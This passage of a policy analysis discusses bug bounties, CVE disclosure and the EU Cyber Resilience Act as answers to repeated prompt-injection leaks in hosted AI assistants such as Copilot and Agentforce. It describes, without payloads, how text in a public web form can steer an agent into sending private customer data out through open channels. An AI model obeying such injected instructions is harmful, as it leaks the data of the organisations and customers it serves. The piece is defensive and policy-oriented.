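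Bounties also suit browsers better than assistants because each repaired memory error leaves one fewer in the program, although engineers may add others. An assistant that follows strangers' instructions can leak data through any open outgoing channel, including any the vendor adds later, such as a connection to Slack. Paying for each reported leak reduces the number of open channels, but a new feature can quickly reverse that progress.

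### Paying for the class

Programs could reward attention to the cause by paying for whole classes of flaw. Microsoft did this for Windows in 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated the system's built-in protections, and up to $50,000 more for an idea that would defend against the technique. Researchers could earn more by breaking a general defence than by finding an ordinary bug.

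A vendor of AI agents could publish a specific promise, for example that text from a public form can't cause private data to leave the company. It would pay a large award to anyone who broke the promise, and a bonus if the attack resembled one it had already fixed. SalesBleed would have earned both. The bonus would also give the vendor a financial reason to look for related flaws before closing a case, though it would be small compared with the cost of a redesign.

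The main difficulty is deciding which leaks belong to the same class. Finders want each leak to count separately, while vendors save money by treating several as one. If Salesforce paid once for "injection through Web-to-Lead" and rejected every later report, the class award would have the same effect as Google's list of known issues. To avoid that, vendors would have to pay the class award in addition to rewards for individual leaks.

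Microsoft's exclusion for flaws under broad investigation could also have a time limit. A company still wouldn't have to pay for repeated examples while it worked on a general repair, but payments would resume if the repair didn't arrive within, say, six months. The limit would keep an unfinished repair from suppressing reports indefinitely.

### Publishing every hosted leak

The CVE Program could require vendors to publish a record for every confirmed leak in a hosted assistant, even if customers can do nothing about it. SalesBleed and PipeLeak would then appear in the same catalogue as EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and buyers could see which products had leaked through the same entry point more than once.

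Microsoft's handling of SearchLeak and CoSnitch shows why identifiers alone would not be enough. It gave each attack an identifier, but its short descriptions don't mention that both began with the same part of a link. The records can also cause confusion about basic facts. The Next Web found a score of 6.5 for SearchLeak in both Microsoft's record and the National Vulnerability Database, although other coverage had reported that the database listed 7.5.

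A more useful record would include the entry point, the exfiltration channel and any earlier leak that shared either of them. It could also show whether the vendor blocked one address, blocked a whole type of channel or limited what the agent could access. Vendors might object that such details help attackers. This objection is stronger if the cause remains and the details point to untested channels, and weak once the vendor has repaired a hosted service and the finder has published a full account.

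Under such a rule, vendors would need staff to write the records, and companies that test their products carefully would appear to have more flaws than companies that don't. Some vendors might respond by calling fewer reports vulnerabilities, which would shift the dispute to what counts as a vulnerability without making any more information public.

### Does European law require reports?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices on the EU market. It also covers a manufacturer's remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Services used only through a browser generally fall outside the Act, though other EU cybersecurity rules may apply to the provider.

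Hosted assistants fall on both sides of this line. Microsoft offers Copilot in Windows and as a phone app, and neither works without Microsoft's servers, so the Act probably covers those servers. Agentforce is harder to classify because employees often use it on Salesforce's website. If they use it through a Salesforce phone app, the same argument could apply.

The Act's reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security.

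These duties would not have applied to a leak that only researchers had demonstrated. No published account describes criminals using any of the five leaks, so Microsoft and Salesforce would probably have had nothing to report even if the Act had been in force throughout. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public, so customers could not rely on them alone to learn that a leak had recurred.

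The Act's broader requirements, which apply from December 11, 2027, are more relevant to the cause. Manufacturers will have to supply products with secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can reach them, and deal with vulnerabilities without delay. They must also publish information about the flaws they have fixed, though they may wait if publishing it would create a greater risk.

A regulator could use these requirements to ask why an agent that reads a public form needs access to every customer account by default. A manufacturer couldn't answer by showing that it had closed the last reported channel, because the question is about the agent's design. But the Act doesn't mention prompt injection, and it requires security appropriate to the risk, not complete protection. A vendor could argue that an approved list of addresses and a confirmation prompt meet that standard, and European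 authorities haven't yet decided whether they do.
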